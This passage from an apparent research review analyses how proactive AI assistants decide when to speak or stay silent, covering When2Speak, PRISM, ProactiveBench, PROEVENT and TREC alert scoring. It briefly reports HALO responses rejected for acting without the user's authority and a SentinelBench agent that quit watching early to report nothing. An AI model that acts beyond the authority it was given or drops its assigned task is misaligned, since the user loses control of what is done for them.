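| Accuracy | +1 for a correct decision, −1 for a wrong one | Teaches the basic choice |
| Soft timing | +0.1 for speaking up to two turns early, −0.1 for speaking more than four turns early | Tolerates a slightly early message |
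| Type bonus | +0.3 if a judge model finds that the type of intervention matches the label | Rewards speaking for the right reason |
| Necessity | −λ for a needless message, with λ = 0.5 in the main runs | Makes interruptions more costly |

This reward led to more interruptions, which is odd because its necessity term penalises them. The type bonus favours speaking, but it is smaller than the penalty. It is also unclear what the judge can assess, since the fine-tuned model outputs only a single character.

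The more likely cause is how Nama and colleagues chose the training examples. They drew half of each batch from points where the AI should speak, because random batches, with about 4 speaking points and 28 silent ones, made the model always stay silent. But balanced batches also give each speaking point about 6.7 times the weight of a silent one (87/13). This is equivalent to treating a missed message as 6.7 times as bad as a needless one, which lowers the threshold for speaking from 50% to about 13%.

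A run that used only the accuracy term supports this explanation. That term treats both errors alike, yet the run's missed intervention rate was 0.201, far below the fine-tuned model's 0.521, and its false interruption rate was 0.213. Adding the other three terms made the model slightly quieter, raising the missed intervention rate to 0.246 and lowering the false interruption rate to 0.170.

Changing λ had no consistent effect either. As the penalty rose from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1, the average false interruption rate went from 0.195 to 0.227 to 0.214. If the code follows the published formula, this may be because the size of the penalty cancels out during training. For each conversation, the model generates eight answers. The method subtracts the average of the eight rewards from each reward, then divides by their standard deviation. Suppose silence is right and two of the eight answers speak.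 With no penalty, the six silent answers get +1 and the other two get −1, which become about +0.58 and −1.73. With λ = 1, the two wrong answers get −2, but the results after division are the same.

A penalty can affect the model under other versions of the method. Mendi and Bent trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of +1 for a correct decision, 0 for a needless message and −0.5 for a missed one. In a single run, the missed intervention rate fell from 0.579 to 0.158, but the false interruption rate rose from 0.232 to 0.790. They concluded that such rewards only trade one error for the other.

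Varying the share of speaking examples in fine-tuning gave a similar result. Raising it from 13% to 50% lowered macro-F1 from 0.455 to 0.357. Yet at the 50% share, the model had a 0.66 probability of ranking a randomly chosen speaking point above a randomly chosen silent one, about the same as the 0.64 before any fine-tuning.

Readers of the When2Speak paper could easily underestimate the loss in macro-F1, because the text describes it as a slight 0.036. That figure comes from a single run with a missed intervention rate of 0.246. The lower rate of 0.186 is an average of three runs, for which macro-F1 fell by 0.067, from 0.740 to 0.673.

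The paper also sets too weak a condition when it calls the final model "strictly preferable" wherever a missed message is more disruptive than occasional over-speaking. Reinforcement learning added about 159 needless messages per 1,000 points and avoided about 44 misses, so the final model is preferable only if a miss is at least 3.7 times as bad as a needless message. In the group chat described earlier, where only 4 of 200 messages a day need an answer, the same rates would add 36 needless messages and avoid 1.3 misses, so a miss would have to be 27 times as bad.

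Nama and colleagues aimed for a false interruption rate of at most 0.10, but none of the models trained with reinforcement learning met that target. They suggest using the probability of the speak character to adjust the cut-off after training, as a later case does. If d′ stayed at 1.65, a model with a false interruption rate of 0.10 would miss about 36% of the due messages.

### One character or a whole reply

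These results come from a version of the data in which the model outputs only "<" when it should speak. Nama and colleagues also trained models on a second version, which has the AI's full reply in place of "<". This is more convenient for a product, because one model decides whether to speak and writes the message in a single step. But these models missed between 74% and 79% of the messages they should have sent, compared with about half for the same models trained on "<" alone. The models trained on full replies also almost never interrupted, with false interruption rates below 0.01.

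One explanation is that ">" has an advantage because every silent turn begins with it, while replies can begin with many different tokens. Suppose the model gives ">" a probability of 40%, "Actually" 25%, "The" 20% and "I" 15%. The total probability of speaking is 60%, but a program that picks the most likely token will choose silence. If every reply began with "<", that token would get the whole 60% and the model would speak.

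The error rates fit this explanation. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on full replies, d′ is about 1.72, slightly higher than for the version trained on the bare character. So the model seems to recognise the right moments just as well but has a much stronger bias towards silence. A simple remedy to test is training the model to write "<" before the reply.

The single model in DiscussLLM also learned from full replies, so it may have the same bias. If it does, the bias would have looked like an improvement in interruption accuracy.

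### How far the triggers resemble real talk

DiscussLLM and When2Speak tested their models only on conversations from the same generators that wrote their training data, so a model could score well by learning the generator's habits. When2Speak's prompt also told the generator to leave out all punctuation, so a trained model may have seen few question marks, which are one of the most useful cues in a real chat.

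Language models also write unusually orderly conversations. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues, 2026) compared real meetings and debates with continuations by three models. When GPT-4.1 wrote 30 turns in one go, misunderstandings, interruptions and digressions almost disappeared. A judge model gave these continuations 9.7 out of 10 for collaborativeness and the human ones 5.7. Asking GPT-4.1 to include these behaviours as often as people do lowered its score only to 9.4.

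Both training datasets appear to use the same method of writing a whole discussion at once, so When2Speak's instructions for varied styles may have had less effect than intended. Still, Nama and colleagues found disagreement in 17% of its conversations, about the share that would have been assigned "frequent disagreements", one of the six styles. Kamoi and colleagues tested different writer models and more formal settings, so the gap in these datasets could be larger or smaller.

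Messy conversations are harder for a gatekeeper policy because many apparent triggers resolve themselves. Someone gets a date wrong and corrects it a moment later, or the group moves on from a question without answering it. The prompts for both datasets require a clear trigger that the AI then answers. Wang and colleagues found that people tended to agree on the timing of a message when it had a clear trigger, such as a direct question about a bus fare. They disagreed more about messages that would fit in several places, such as a snack suggestion that suited both the first mention of food and a much later one. The synthetic datasets therefore probably contain too many easy cases.

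*Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice agent that joins a meeting with a document about the topic and speaks up when the group misses or misstates a fact. Its test conversations make synthetic triggers harder by pairing each type that calls for a message with a counterpart that calls for silence. For example, if one speaker misstates a number and the other accepts it, the agent should step in. In the counterpart, the speakers correct the number themselves within two turns, and the agent should say nothing. A model that had only learned to react to false claims would fail on the second version.

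Jarvis stayed silent in 97% of the cases the group had resolved. For self-corrections, this figure covers only the time after the correction, because Oh and colleagues count earlier interruptions separately. Jarvis responded to 91% of unanswered questions and 77% of uncorrected false claims, so most of its failures were messages it should have responded to but didn't. Of the 166 false claims it missed, it missed 44 because it waited another turn to see whether the problem would persist and never came back to it.

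These test conversations are synthetic too, but Oh and colleagues also tried Jarvis in live meetings with 23 people. Together, Jarvis and the participants resolved 74% of the errors the researchers had planted and 72% of those that arose spontaneously. Because these rates are similar, planted errors may be a fair substitute for real ones in meetings about a shared document, although the rates include errors that people corrected without Jarvis's help.

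## Desktop suggestions: a model that gates itself against a separate trigger

In a meeting or group chat, an assistant can read what people say to each other. An assistant that watches someone work at a computer sees only their actions, such as opening a file, searching for a phrase or closing a tab, and must infer from these whether the person would like help. In a self-gating design, the language model that writes the suggestion also makes this judgment, while in a design with a separate trigger, such as GroupGPT, a smaller model makes it. Researchers have tested both designs on the same 233 desktop events.

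### Events, suggestions and a trained judge

The events come from ProactiveBench, the benchmark that Lu and colleagues released with their Proactive Agent in 2024. Monitoring software recorded people's typing, mouse clicks, clipboard and browsing, and a language model turned the records into short descriptions. At each event, the model being tested proposes a task or writes "null". In one example, the user switches to a code editor and does nothing there. The model offers to open a terminal, and the offer is marked as rejected.

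Lu and colleagues trained a language model to judge answers in the user's place, so that they would not have to ask people about every one. The judge learned from 1,640 cases marked by three annotators, and it agreed with the annotators' majority on 110 of 120 further cases. The published agreement rates imply that the test had 60 suggestions and 60 silences. The judge was right about all the suggestions but only 50 of the silences, so it is less reliable on silence, the choice that matters most for a gatekeeper policy. The test also left out poor suggestions made to users who did need help.

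This judge rejected 51.85% of GPT-4o's suggestions, the false-alarm figure discussed earlier, many of them because of their content. When GPT-4o could offer up to three suggestions at once and the judge needed to accept only one, the rejected share fell to 36.44%, although GPT-4o made suggestions about as often as before.

Lu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the judge's verdict on a draft and let it revise. GPT-4o often withdrew its suggestion instead. Its recall fell from 98.11% to 56.76%, while the share of its suggestions that were rejected fell only to 44.74%.

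### PRISM's two estimates

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, keep the decision inside the assistant but make it explicit. At each event, PRISM takes these steps:

1. A fast pass estimates the probability that the user needs help (p_need) and the probability that they would accept an offer (p_accept).
2. The program calculates a threshold from p_need, the cost of a false alarm (F) and the cost of a miss (M): threshold = F / (F + p_need × M).
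3. If p_accept is within 0.1 of the threshold, a slower pass reasons about the case before deciding.
4. PRISM makes the offer only if p_accept reaches the threshold.

If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.36 when the user almost certainly needs help (p_need = 0.9) and 0.83 when they probably don't (p_need = 0.1). An offer with a 60% chance of acceptance would therefore reach someone stuck on a failing test but not someone rearranging windows on their desktop.

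This is Horvitz's threshold with p_need as an extra factor, which is questionable because the derivation multiplies need and acceptance as if they were independent. People mostly accept help because they need it. If every accepted offer met a need, the probability that an offer is both needed and accepted would be p_accept, and the threshold in the example would always be 0.33. The extra factor would then make PRISM offer help less often than the stated costs justify.

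The paper's appendix also gives a different formula, in which the threshold rises with need, and describes it as the default in the code. That formula would make the model interrupt people more readily when they didn't need help. The results fit the first formula better. When Fu and colleagues raised the penalty for false alarms relative to misses, recall fell from 100% to 90%, whereas under the appendix formula the model should have spoken more often.

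Fu and colleagues ran a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, on the training events. They kept 1,800 of the resulting examples, favouring those with accepted offers and accurate probability estimates, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them.

PRISM uses the slow pass for about 11% of events. In one comparison, this lowered the rejected share from 28.92% to 21.19% and used only 6% more tokens. Using the slow pass for every event gave a rejected share of 24.83%, which is worse than using it selectively. However, another table in the paper reports 26.93% for what appear to be the same settings as the 21.19%, so the benefit of selective reasoning could be much smaller.

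### Fewer rejections, but hardly any silence

In PRISM's main result, the share of suggestions that were rejected fell to 22.94%, from 50.22% for Lu and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, while recall stayed at 98.88%. PRISM's published scores match 178 accepted suggestions, 53 rejected ones, 2 missed needs and no events where it was right to stay silent and did so. It therefore spoke at 231 of the 233 events, so the lower rejection rate does not show that it learned when to hold back.

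By the same calculation, DeepSeek-R1, PRISM's teacher, spoke at about 217 events and was correctly silent at 13. The untrained Qwen3-8B spoke at only about 61% of events. Training raised its recall from 73.79% to 98.88% but lowered the rejected share by less than four points, from 26.67%. On this evidence, PRISM learned to write more acceptable suggestions but almost stopped being silent.

The comparison with the earlier model also involves two judges. Fu and colleagues replaced the trained judge with a majority vote of three large language models, but their figures for five earlier systems match Lu and colleagues' published results to two decimal places, so those figures appear to be copied.

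The choice of judge may matter a great deal. The untrained Qwen3-8B has a rejected share of 26.67% in the PRISM paper but 84.93% in a later study that used the trained judge. This 58-point gap is more than twice the improvement credited to PRISM, though the two studies may also have used different prompts.

The comparison with DeepSeek-R1, PRISM's teacher, is fairer because the same judges assessed both systems. PRISM's rejected share was 4.7 points lower with a simulated judge and about 4 points lower with seven volunteers, so the improvement doesn't depend on using a simulated judge.

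### A graph that decides before the language model

In the later study, *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a small separate model to decide when to act and to choose the context that the language model receives.

Suppose the user opens `email_filter.py` in Visual Studio Code. The program adds this event to a graph and connects it to the file, the application, categories such as "Python file", and the previous event. If the user returns to the file 20 minutes later, the new event connects to the same file, so the two visits are two steps apart in the graph, however much happened in between.

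A neural network represents each item in the graph as a list of numbers, based on its text and type and, for events, the time since the previous event. It then updates each item's numbers three times, using the numbers of neighbouring items. Finally, it outputs the probability that the latest event warrants help and a relevance score for each file, application, search or category connected to that event.

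If the probability is at least 0.5, the program sends a language model the last five events and up to 20 of the scored items. The model writes the suggestion, following instructions to offer something concrete about the top item, such as a summary of the file. The same trigger, threshold and instructions work with any language model, and Liu and colleagues tested 14.

### Where the improvement comes from

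The graph raised F1 for all 14 models, by 16.7 points on average. The table shows the average F1 for each version of the system, to separate the effects of its parts.

| Who decides when to speak | What the language model receives | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Benchmark's original prompt | 57.3 |
| Language model | New instructions on style | 61.3 |
| Graph trigger | Random items from the training data | 65.4 |
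| Nobody: it speaks at every event | Items chosen by the graph | 70.7 |
| Graph trigger | Items chosen by the graph | 74.0 |

The full system beats the self-gating model with similar style instructions by 12.7 points. Replacing random items with relevant ones adds 8.6 points, while the trigger adds only 3.2. These two figures needn't add up to 12.7, because each measures the effect of removing one part while keeping the other.

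The system that speaks at every event also beats the self-gating model, by more than 9 points. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the self-gating model had no list of relevant items, no instructions for using one and none of the three worked examples that the other versions received. A better test would give it all of these and still let it stay silent.

One of the paper's examples shows why context affects the score so much. A user is editing `brandResearch.md`. The judge accepts an offer to improve the file's structure but rejects an offer to add a section on audience engagement. Both offers come at the same moment, so timing doesn't explain the difference. Better offers can therefore lower the rejected share even if the assistant interrupts just as often.

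### How good the trigger is

Liu and colleagues also measured the trigger on its own using AUC, the probability that a trigger scores a randomly chosen event that requires help higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect trigger gives 1.

The graph trigger scored 0.738, the best of nine designs. The best language model used as a trigger scored 0.668. Another small language model, fine-tuned to write the suggestion and counted as silent if it wrote none, scored 0.505, barely better than guessing.

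Even the best trigger therefore puts more than a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order. If its scores follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.738 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.9, compared with 1.65 for the fine-tuned model in When2Speak. Limiting false interruptions to 10% would then mean missing about 65% of the events that require help.

At the threshold Liu and colleagues used, the trigger fires on about 81% of the test events, although only about 24% require help. One reason may be that 88% of the training events were labelled as needing a suggestion. Liu and colleagues reduced the weight of those examples, but apparently not enough to make the trigger selective.

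The trigger also seems to fire more often when there is something to make a suggestion about. It fires on 92% of events that mention a file, application or similar item and on 59% of the others. Help is needed in 26% of the first group and 19% of the second, a much smaller difference.

### Quiet models become talkative

Several newer models were already fairly quiet with the benchmark's original prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a recall of 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 71%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 84% and Claude Opus 4.7 86%. Not all newer models were quiet, though, since GPT-5.4 reached 98% and Claude Haiku 4.5 99%. Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model, was also quiet, with a recall of only 27% in Lu and colleagues' original test.

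The next table shows approximate error rates calculated from the published scores. Like the benchmark, these rates count every rejected suggestion as a moment when silence was right.

| Model | Missed, original prompt | Missed, with graph | False interruptions, original prompt | False interruptions, with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 3% | 94% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 2% | 70% | 63% |
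| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 2% | 50% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14% | 2% | 39% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 3% | 37% | 65% |

Of these five, only DeepSeek-V4-Pro missed needs at a higher rate than it interrupted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed needs more often than most models but still spoke at about half the points where it should have been silent.

The graph makes all five models behave similarly because the same trigger decides for each of them. Qwen3-8B interrupts less often, but the three models that had interrupted least now do so more often. Whether this is better for their users depends on how harmful each of the two errors is, which F1 doesn't measure.

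### When silence and speech are both acceptable

F1 also favours speaking at events where the user would accept either silence or a good suggestion. An accepted suggestion at one of these events raises F1, while an accepted silence leaves it unchanged. According to the benchmark's annotations, silence is acceptable at about 51% of the test events, including about 14% where every suggestion is unacceptable. That leaves about 37% where either choice is acceptable.

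For example, a system might handle 100 such events, catch all 24 that require help and make 10 unwanted suggestions. If it stays silent at the 37 optional events, its F1 is 48 / 58, or 0.83. If it makes a suggestion at all 37 and the user accepts each one, its F1 rises to 122 / 132, or 0.92, even though it has interrupted the user 37 more times without meeting any further need.

Claude Opus 4.7 showed a similar pattern. With the graph, it made about 47 more suggestions across the 233 events. Accepted suggestions rose by about 35 and rejected ones by 13. But missed needs fell by only about 12, while correct silences fell by about 35. Its F1 rose from 74.4 to 79.9, but its accuracy, which counts correct silences, hardly changed.

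The whole system looks less impressive when measured by accuracy. The trained judge rejected silence at only about 34% of the test events, so a program that never spoke would be about 66% accurate, which is also the average for the 14 models with the graph. Such a program is useless, but a user who valued a good suggestion and a well-chosen silence equally would have no more reason to complain about it than about the average model.

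### A check with human judges

In *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), twenty human annotators assessed 8,000 responses from ten recent models in simulated situations involving email, calendars, chats and personal files. Each model could look up more information before it decided whether to act. The annotators also recorded why they rejected a response, which separates bad timing from bad content better than a rejection alone.

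Of the 3,575 rejected responses, 61.2% were too early or went too far, for example by acting without the user's authority. Only about 6% were silent when the user needed help. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was so quiet on the older desktop benchmark, took no action in just 2.6% of its 800 responses and was wrong to do so in only one. Its low recall on the older benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how it behaves with other instructions and tasks.

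The two models with the most acceptable responses, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5, also stayed silent most often, about 30% of the time. The annotators rejected between a fifth and a quarter of those silences. Each response had only one annotator, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the scenarios, but the results don't rely on a language model to judge what users want.

### Paying to hear that nothing is needed

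Like a heartbeat, a self-gating desktop assistant costs money even when it stays silent. Lu and colleagues' desktop demo checks every 15 seconds by default, or 240 times an hour. *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026), which describes a system that runs machine-learning experiments, estimates that 180 idle checks of about 2,000 tokens each would cost $0.94 over 15 hours with a Claude Sonnet model. As a rough estimate, the desktop demo would cost about $1.25 an hour at the same price per check, or $10 for an eight-hour day.

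The graph trigger takes 11 milliseconds per event on a server and 14 on a laptop, and needs about 220 megabytes of memory. A call to one of the 14 language models takes 1.5 to 22 seconds, but the trigger avoids that call only when it doesn't fire. If real activity resembled the test events, the system would still make about 194 of the 240 hourly calls, a reduction of 19%, and the user would receive more than three suggestions a minute. The four- to sevenfold speed-up that Liu and colleagues report compares the trigger alone with small language models doing the same job.

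Repeated checks use many more tokens if the model rereads all its earlier ones. In a simulation in *The Agent Board* (2026), a small language model checked on a remote job every 15 minutes and kept its full history. A ten-minute job used 273 tokens on average, and a 24-hour job used 152,025. Each check adds text that all later checks must read, so doubling the number of checks roughly quadruples the total. Starting each check without the history reduced the total for the 24-hour job to 11,881.

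An ordinary program can sometimes do the waiting. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks such as watching a website for a job advert or a share price. One version of the agent could pause for a chosen time and look again. The other could hand the waiting to a program that compared the page's text with an earlier copy every second and called the language model only for new changes.

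| GPT-5.4 agent | Median cost, tasks up to 10 minutes | Median cost, tasks up to 40 minutes | Success, tasks up to 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses and looks again | $1.17 | $4.65 | 56% |
| Program watches for changes | $0.23 | $0.48 | 69% |

The pausing agent often waited only 5 or 10 seconds, or not at all. It also had trouble staying quiet. In 20 of the 100 tasks, the awaited event never happened, and the right response was to keep watching until time ran out. In the shorter tests, the pausing agent did this in 70% of those tasks, compared with 95% for the other agent. The pausing agent sometimes stopped watching early just to report that it had found nothing.

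The program that watched for changes was slightly slower, with a median delay of 52 seconds between the event and the agent's response in the shorter tests, compared with 42 for the pausing agent. It is also better suited to monitoring a page of job adverts than to watching someone work at a computer. The page changes occasionally, and the user has said which change matters. Someone working at a computer changes what is on the screen every few seconds and hasn't asked for anything, so a program that reacted to every change would call the language model almost constantly.

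## Reporting only what is new: calendar updates from chats and news alerts to phones

An assistant that updates a calendar from a chat has to understand the messages and know what was already arranged. A message about Friday's dinner might move it to eight o'clock or just say that a friend is looking forward to it. A program can find what is new on a web page by comparing the text with an earlier copy, but this doesn't work in a chat, where every message is new text and few change anyone's plans.

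PROEVENT, the calendar benchmark mentioned earlier, tests whether language models can report only what is new. An older series of experiments at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) dealt with news alerts to phones. The systems predate today's language models, but the organisers spent four years working out how to score alerts that repeat old news and days with no news.

### Writing only the changes

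In PROEVENT, a model keeps the calendar of a user called Jerry. Li and colleagues divide time into fixed windows. For each window, the model receives the current calendar and the new messages from one or more chats. It then lists the operations needed: insert an event, update one detail of an event, or delete an event. If nothing has changed, it should output the no-action token, which is an empty list, `[]`.

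Suppose Jerry's calendar already has dinner with Ana on Friday at 19:00. These invented messages show what the model should do.

| New messages | Correct output |
|---|---|
| "Looking forward to dinner on Friday!" | `[]` |
| "Could we do 8 instead?" "Sorry, I can't." | `[]` |
| "Could we do 8 instead?" "Fine by me." | Update the start time to 20:00 |
| "I'm ill, so let's cancel Friday." "OK, get well soon!" | Delete the dinner |

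Without the calendar, the model couldn't tell whether the first message refers to a new dinner or one it had already entered. A line in the calendar gives it this information, so it doesn't need the whole chat history. The model can still insert the same dinner twice, though.

Li and colleagues first generated a schedule for each event, including its later changes, then had a language model write matching chats. They therefore know which operations are correct in each window and don't need a judge to decide whether a response was useful. They also added distractions, such as off-topic chatter, plans that don't involve Jerry, and failed attempts to arrange something.

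### Acting when nothing has changed

Most of the models made unneeded calendar changes far more often than they missed needed ones. The table shows the results for which both error rates are available, with balanced accuracy calculated from those rates.

| System | False interruption rate | Missed intervention rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | 48.1% | 22.6% | 0.65 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 96.6% | 21.7% | 0.41 |
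| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.5% | 21.9% | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, encouraged to be proactive | 96.9% | 1.4% | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, asked first whether a response is needed | 26.5% | 8.5% | 0.83 |
| People | 0% | 1.6% | 0.99 |

GPT-5.1 had the lowest false interruption rate of any model, at 24.0%. DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 42.7%, and the largest Qwen-3 model 77.5%.

With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than a policy that always writes an operation or never does, either of which would have a balanced accuracy of 0.5. It wrote at least one operation in 96.5% of the windows where nothing had changed, but in only 78.1% of those where something had. The reason is unclear, but failed plans and other people's appointments may look more like scheduling than some real changes do, such as a request to "invite the same people" as last time.

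The prompt clearly allowed silence. It included an instruction to output `[]` if no operation was required, and one of its four worked examples showed this.

ProCoT, a method in which the model first checks whether a response is needed, reduced both missed messages and needless ones, whereas the reinforcement learning used on When2Speak reduced missed messages only by adding needless ones. With ProCoT, d′ rose from about −1.0 to 2.0, so the model became much better at recognising when something had changed. The paper's results table shows the false interruption rate falling from 96.5% to 26.5%, but its discussion gives a smaller fall, from 93.4% to 40.8%.

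ProCoT may have improved the results by having the model reason before answering, rather than by asking whether a response was needed. The ordinary prompt told the model to return only its operations, without an explanation. Any instruction to compare the messages with the calendar first might also have helped. To test this, Li and colleagues could compare ProCoT with a prompt that asks for the same amount of reasoning but doesn't ask whether a response is needed.

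Even the improved rate would be a nuisance. If an assistant checked Jerry's chats 48 times a day and only 2 windows contained a change, DeepSeek-V3.2 would make needless edits in about 44 windows with the ordinary prompt and 12 with ProCoT. A duplicate or invented appointment could later set off a reminder, though the edit itself doesn't interrupt Jerry the way a message does.

The false interruption rate also doesn't show how many of these edits were repeats, because inserting a dinner that is already in the calendar counts the same as inserting somebody else's dentist appointment. Li and colleagues could separate the two errors by checking each needless insertion against the calendar the model received.

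### Why so few calendars were fully correct

GPT-5.1 got 57.3% of events right after all their changes, but only 26.7% of its calendars were correct in every detail. DeepSeek-R1 got 27.2% of calendars fully correct, and people got 90.5%.

A calendar fails if any event in it is wrong, so these two figures are less contradictory than they look. If a model gets each event right 57.3% of the time and the errors are independent, it will get every event right in 33% of two-event calendars and 19% of three-event calendars.

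Reporting only changes also makes a missed change more serious. An assistant that wrote out the whole calendar every time would have another chance to get each event right. With change-only output, an error stays until the model corrects it. PROEVENT gives no credit for such a correction, because it stops tracking an event after the first wrong operation.

When Jerry, the assistant's user, says he won't attend an activity, the model should delete it from his calendar. Instead, models frequently removed Jerry from the list of participants and left the event in place. If another program sends reminders from this calendar, it will still remind Jerry about the event.

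GPT-5.1 also missed changes that people expressed indirectly. On a selected set of these cases, it found 56% of the required operations. This rose to 76% when Li and colleagues replaced phrases such as "the same people" with names, and to 88% when they instead added a reminder to update the calendar. Neither fix helped Qwen-3 32B find more operations, so they may not work for weaker models.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic chats are more structured and repetitive than human conversation. The writing style may not matter much, though. When they rewrote 50 test cases by hand, the model's output changed in 6, compared with 8 when they reran the original cases.

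PROEVENT keeps all the discussion of an event in one chat, which is a more serious limitation for studying repetition. In real life, Ana might agree on dinner in a group chat and then confirm it privately with Jerry as "Friday at the Italian place". The assistant would have to recognise that both chats refer to the same dinner, an ability PROEVENT hardly tests.

### Ten alerts a day, with no credit for repeats

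At TREC, research groups test their systems on shared tasks. From 2015 to 2018, one task was to follow a live sample of about 1% of public Twitter posts and alert people to news about topics they had chosen, such as poll results for the American presidential election. *Overview of the TREC 2016 Real-Time Summarization Track* (Lin, Roegiest and colleagues, 2016) explains that alerts should be relevant, timely and new to the recipient.

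Each system could send at most ten alerts per topic per day, a limit the organisers called a crude way to account for user fatigue. A system could still send all ten about the same piece of news.

To penalise repetition, assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology grouped relevant posts that contained the same information, and a system earned credit for only one post from each group. A later post counted as new if it added something substantive, so the order of posts mattered. "Fire at the station, two people hurt" would count as new after "Fire at the station", but the shorter post would add nothing if it came second.

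The main score for a day was the average credit per alert. A highly relevant alert earned 1, a relevant one 0.5, and an irrelevant or repeated one 0. A system that sends one highly relevant, one relevant and one irrelevant alert scores 1.5 / 3, or 0.5. If it also repeats the first alert's news in different words, its score falls to 1.5 / 4, or 0.375. A second irrelevant alert would lower the score by the same amount, so the score penalises repetition but doesn't show how much of it there was.

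The 2015 scoring could also rank a later alert above an earlier one. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Latency Penalties in Evaluating Push Notification Systems*, describe two systems that report the same event. One sends the first post about the event two hours after it was published. An hour later, another post with the same information appears, and the second system sends it immediately. The 2015 rule measured the delay from the publication of whichever post a system sent, so the first system got no credit and the second got full credit, even though the first had informed the user an hour earlier. From 2016, the organisers measured the delay from the first post in each group of posts with the same information, and reported it separately.

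Repetition may have been easier to avoid in these experiments than it would be with a full news feed. In 2015, about 74% of the groups contained only one relevant post, so there was no second version to send. The systems received only a small sample of Twitter, and a full feed would presumably contain many more versions of each story.

### Scoring a day with no news

The TREC organisers called days with nothing relevant to report about a topic "silent days", and tried three ways of scoring them. One gave every system zero, whatever it did. The other two rewarded systems for staying silent, as this example of four systems on the same silent day shows.

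| Alerts sent | All-or-nothing rule | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Giving every system zero on a silent day is defensible because, as Tan and colleagues point out, a user who receives nothing can't know whether there was any news, and so has no reason to reward the system. But the rule also means that a system loses nothing by sending alerts on such a day. *Overview of the TREC 2017 Real-Time Summarization Track* (Lin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2017) cites later research that judged the rule flawed because its scores tended to reflect how many alerts a system sent.

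The all-or-nothing rule rewards silence, but once a system has sent one needless alert, sending nine more doesn't lower its score. The rule also makes systems hard to tune, since a tiny change in a threshold can move a day's score from 1 to 0. The organisers introduced the proportional rule in 2017 to fix this.

The two rules imply very different thresholds for speaking. Let q be the probability that today is a silent day, and let g be the average credit for an alert on a day with news. Consider a system that will send either one alert or none. Silence earns q under both rules, because it scores 1 on a silent day and 0 otherwise. Sending an alert earns (1 − q)g under the all-or-nothing rule and 0.9q + (1 − q)g under the proportional rule. The system should therefore send the alert when

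- g > q / (1 − q) under the all-or-nothing rule
- g > 0.1q / (1 − q) under the proportional rule.

If a quarter of days are silent, the first threshold is 0.33 and the second is 0.033. Choosing one rule over the other changes how good an alert has to be by a factor of ten, much like changing the ratio of F to M in Horvitz's formula.

### How well a system did by never sending anything

A system that never sends an alert scores 1 on every silent day and 0 on all the others, so its average score is the share of days that are silent. Many real systems scored no higher than this.

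| Year and task | Rule | Score for permanent silence | Systems that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, alerts | All-or-nothing | 0.247 | Fewer than half |
| 2016, alerts | All-or-nothing | 0.234 | 16 of 41 |
| 2017, alerts | All-or-nothing | 0.177 | 32 of 41 |
| 2017, alerts | Proportional | 0.177 | 38 of 41 |
| 2018, email digests | All-or-nothing | 0.756 | 2 of 11 |
| 2018, email digests | Proportional | 0.756 | 9 of 11 |

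The 2018 figures come from *Overview of the TREC 2018 Real-Time Summarization Track* (Sequiera, Tan and Lin, 2018). They concern daily emails, because only live users assessed that year's alerts. About three-quarters of the days were silent, which is closer to the situation of an assistant that rarely has anything to report. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the best system scored only 0.0004 higher than a system that never sent anything.

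The new rule explains only part of the improvement from 2016 to 2017. Even under the old rule, the number of systems that beat permanent silence doubled, from 16 to 32. The systems may have improved, partly because they could now get feedback from users during the test. There were also fewer silent days in 2017, which made permanent silence easier to beat.

The best system in 2016 also got most of its score by staying silent. Its total was 0.270, of which 0.222 came from silent days and only 0.048 from its alerts. It stayed silent on about 95% of the silent days. The system with the highest score from alerts, 0.059, stayed silent on only about 14% of them. It ranked first under the rule that gave no credit for silence and 36th of 41 under the all-or-nothing rule.

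The published definition of a silent day does not seem to account for old news. A day counts as silent only if no posts are relevant to the topic. Suppose a system reports a fire on Monday, and on Tuesday people post about it again without adding anything. Read literally, the definition means Tuesday is not silent. A system that correctly says nothing scores 0 for that day, and so does one that repeats Monday's alert. To reward a system for not repeating itself, the definition would have to depend on what that system had already sent.

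### Asking people whether they had already seen the news

The organisers also sent the alerts to volunteers' phones and asked them to judge each one as relevant, redundant or not relevant. A redundant post was on topic but similar to one the volunteer had already seen. Lin and colleagues then calculated precision twice, counting redundant alerts as failures in the strict version and as successes in the lenient one.

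The verdicts show what share of on-topic alerts were redundant, which is a direct measure of repetition. The next table totals each year's published verdicts across all systems. If several systems sent the same post, its verdicts count once for each system.

| Year | Systems | Relevant and new | Redundant | Redundant share of on-topic alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 41 | 5,784 | 649 | 10% |
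| 2017 | 41 | 35,284 | 8,932 | 20% |
| 2018 | 14 | 20,770 | 429 | 2% |

Each volunteer received alerts from many systems, so a system could get a "redundant" verdict for news it had never sent before. This was probably less common in 2018, when there were only 14 systems. In 2017, the app also displayed the newest posts first, so someone could read an update and then mark the original report as redundant. For these reasons, the verdicts don't show that systems became twice as repetitive in 2017 and then almost solved the problem.

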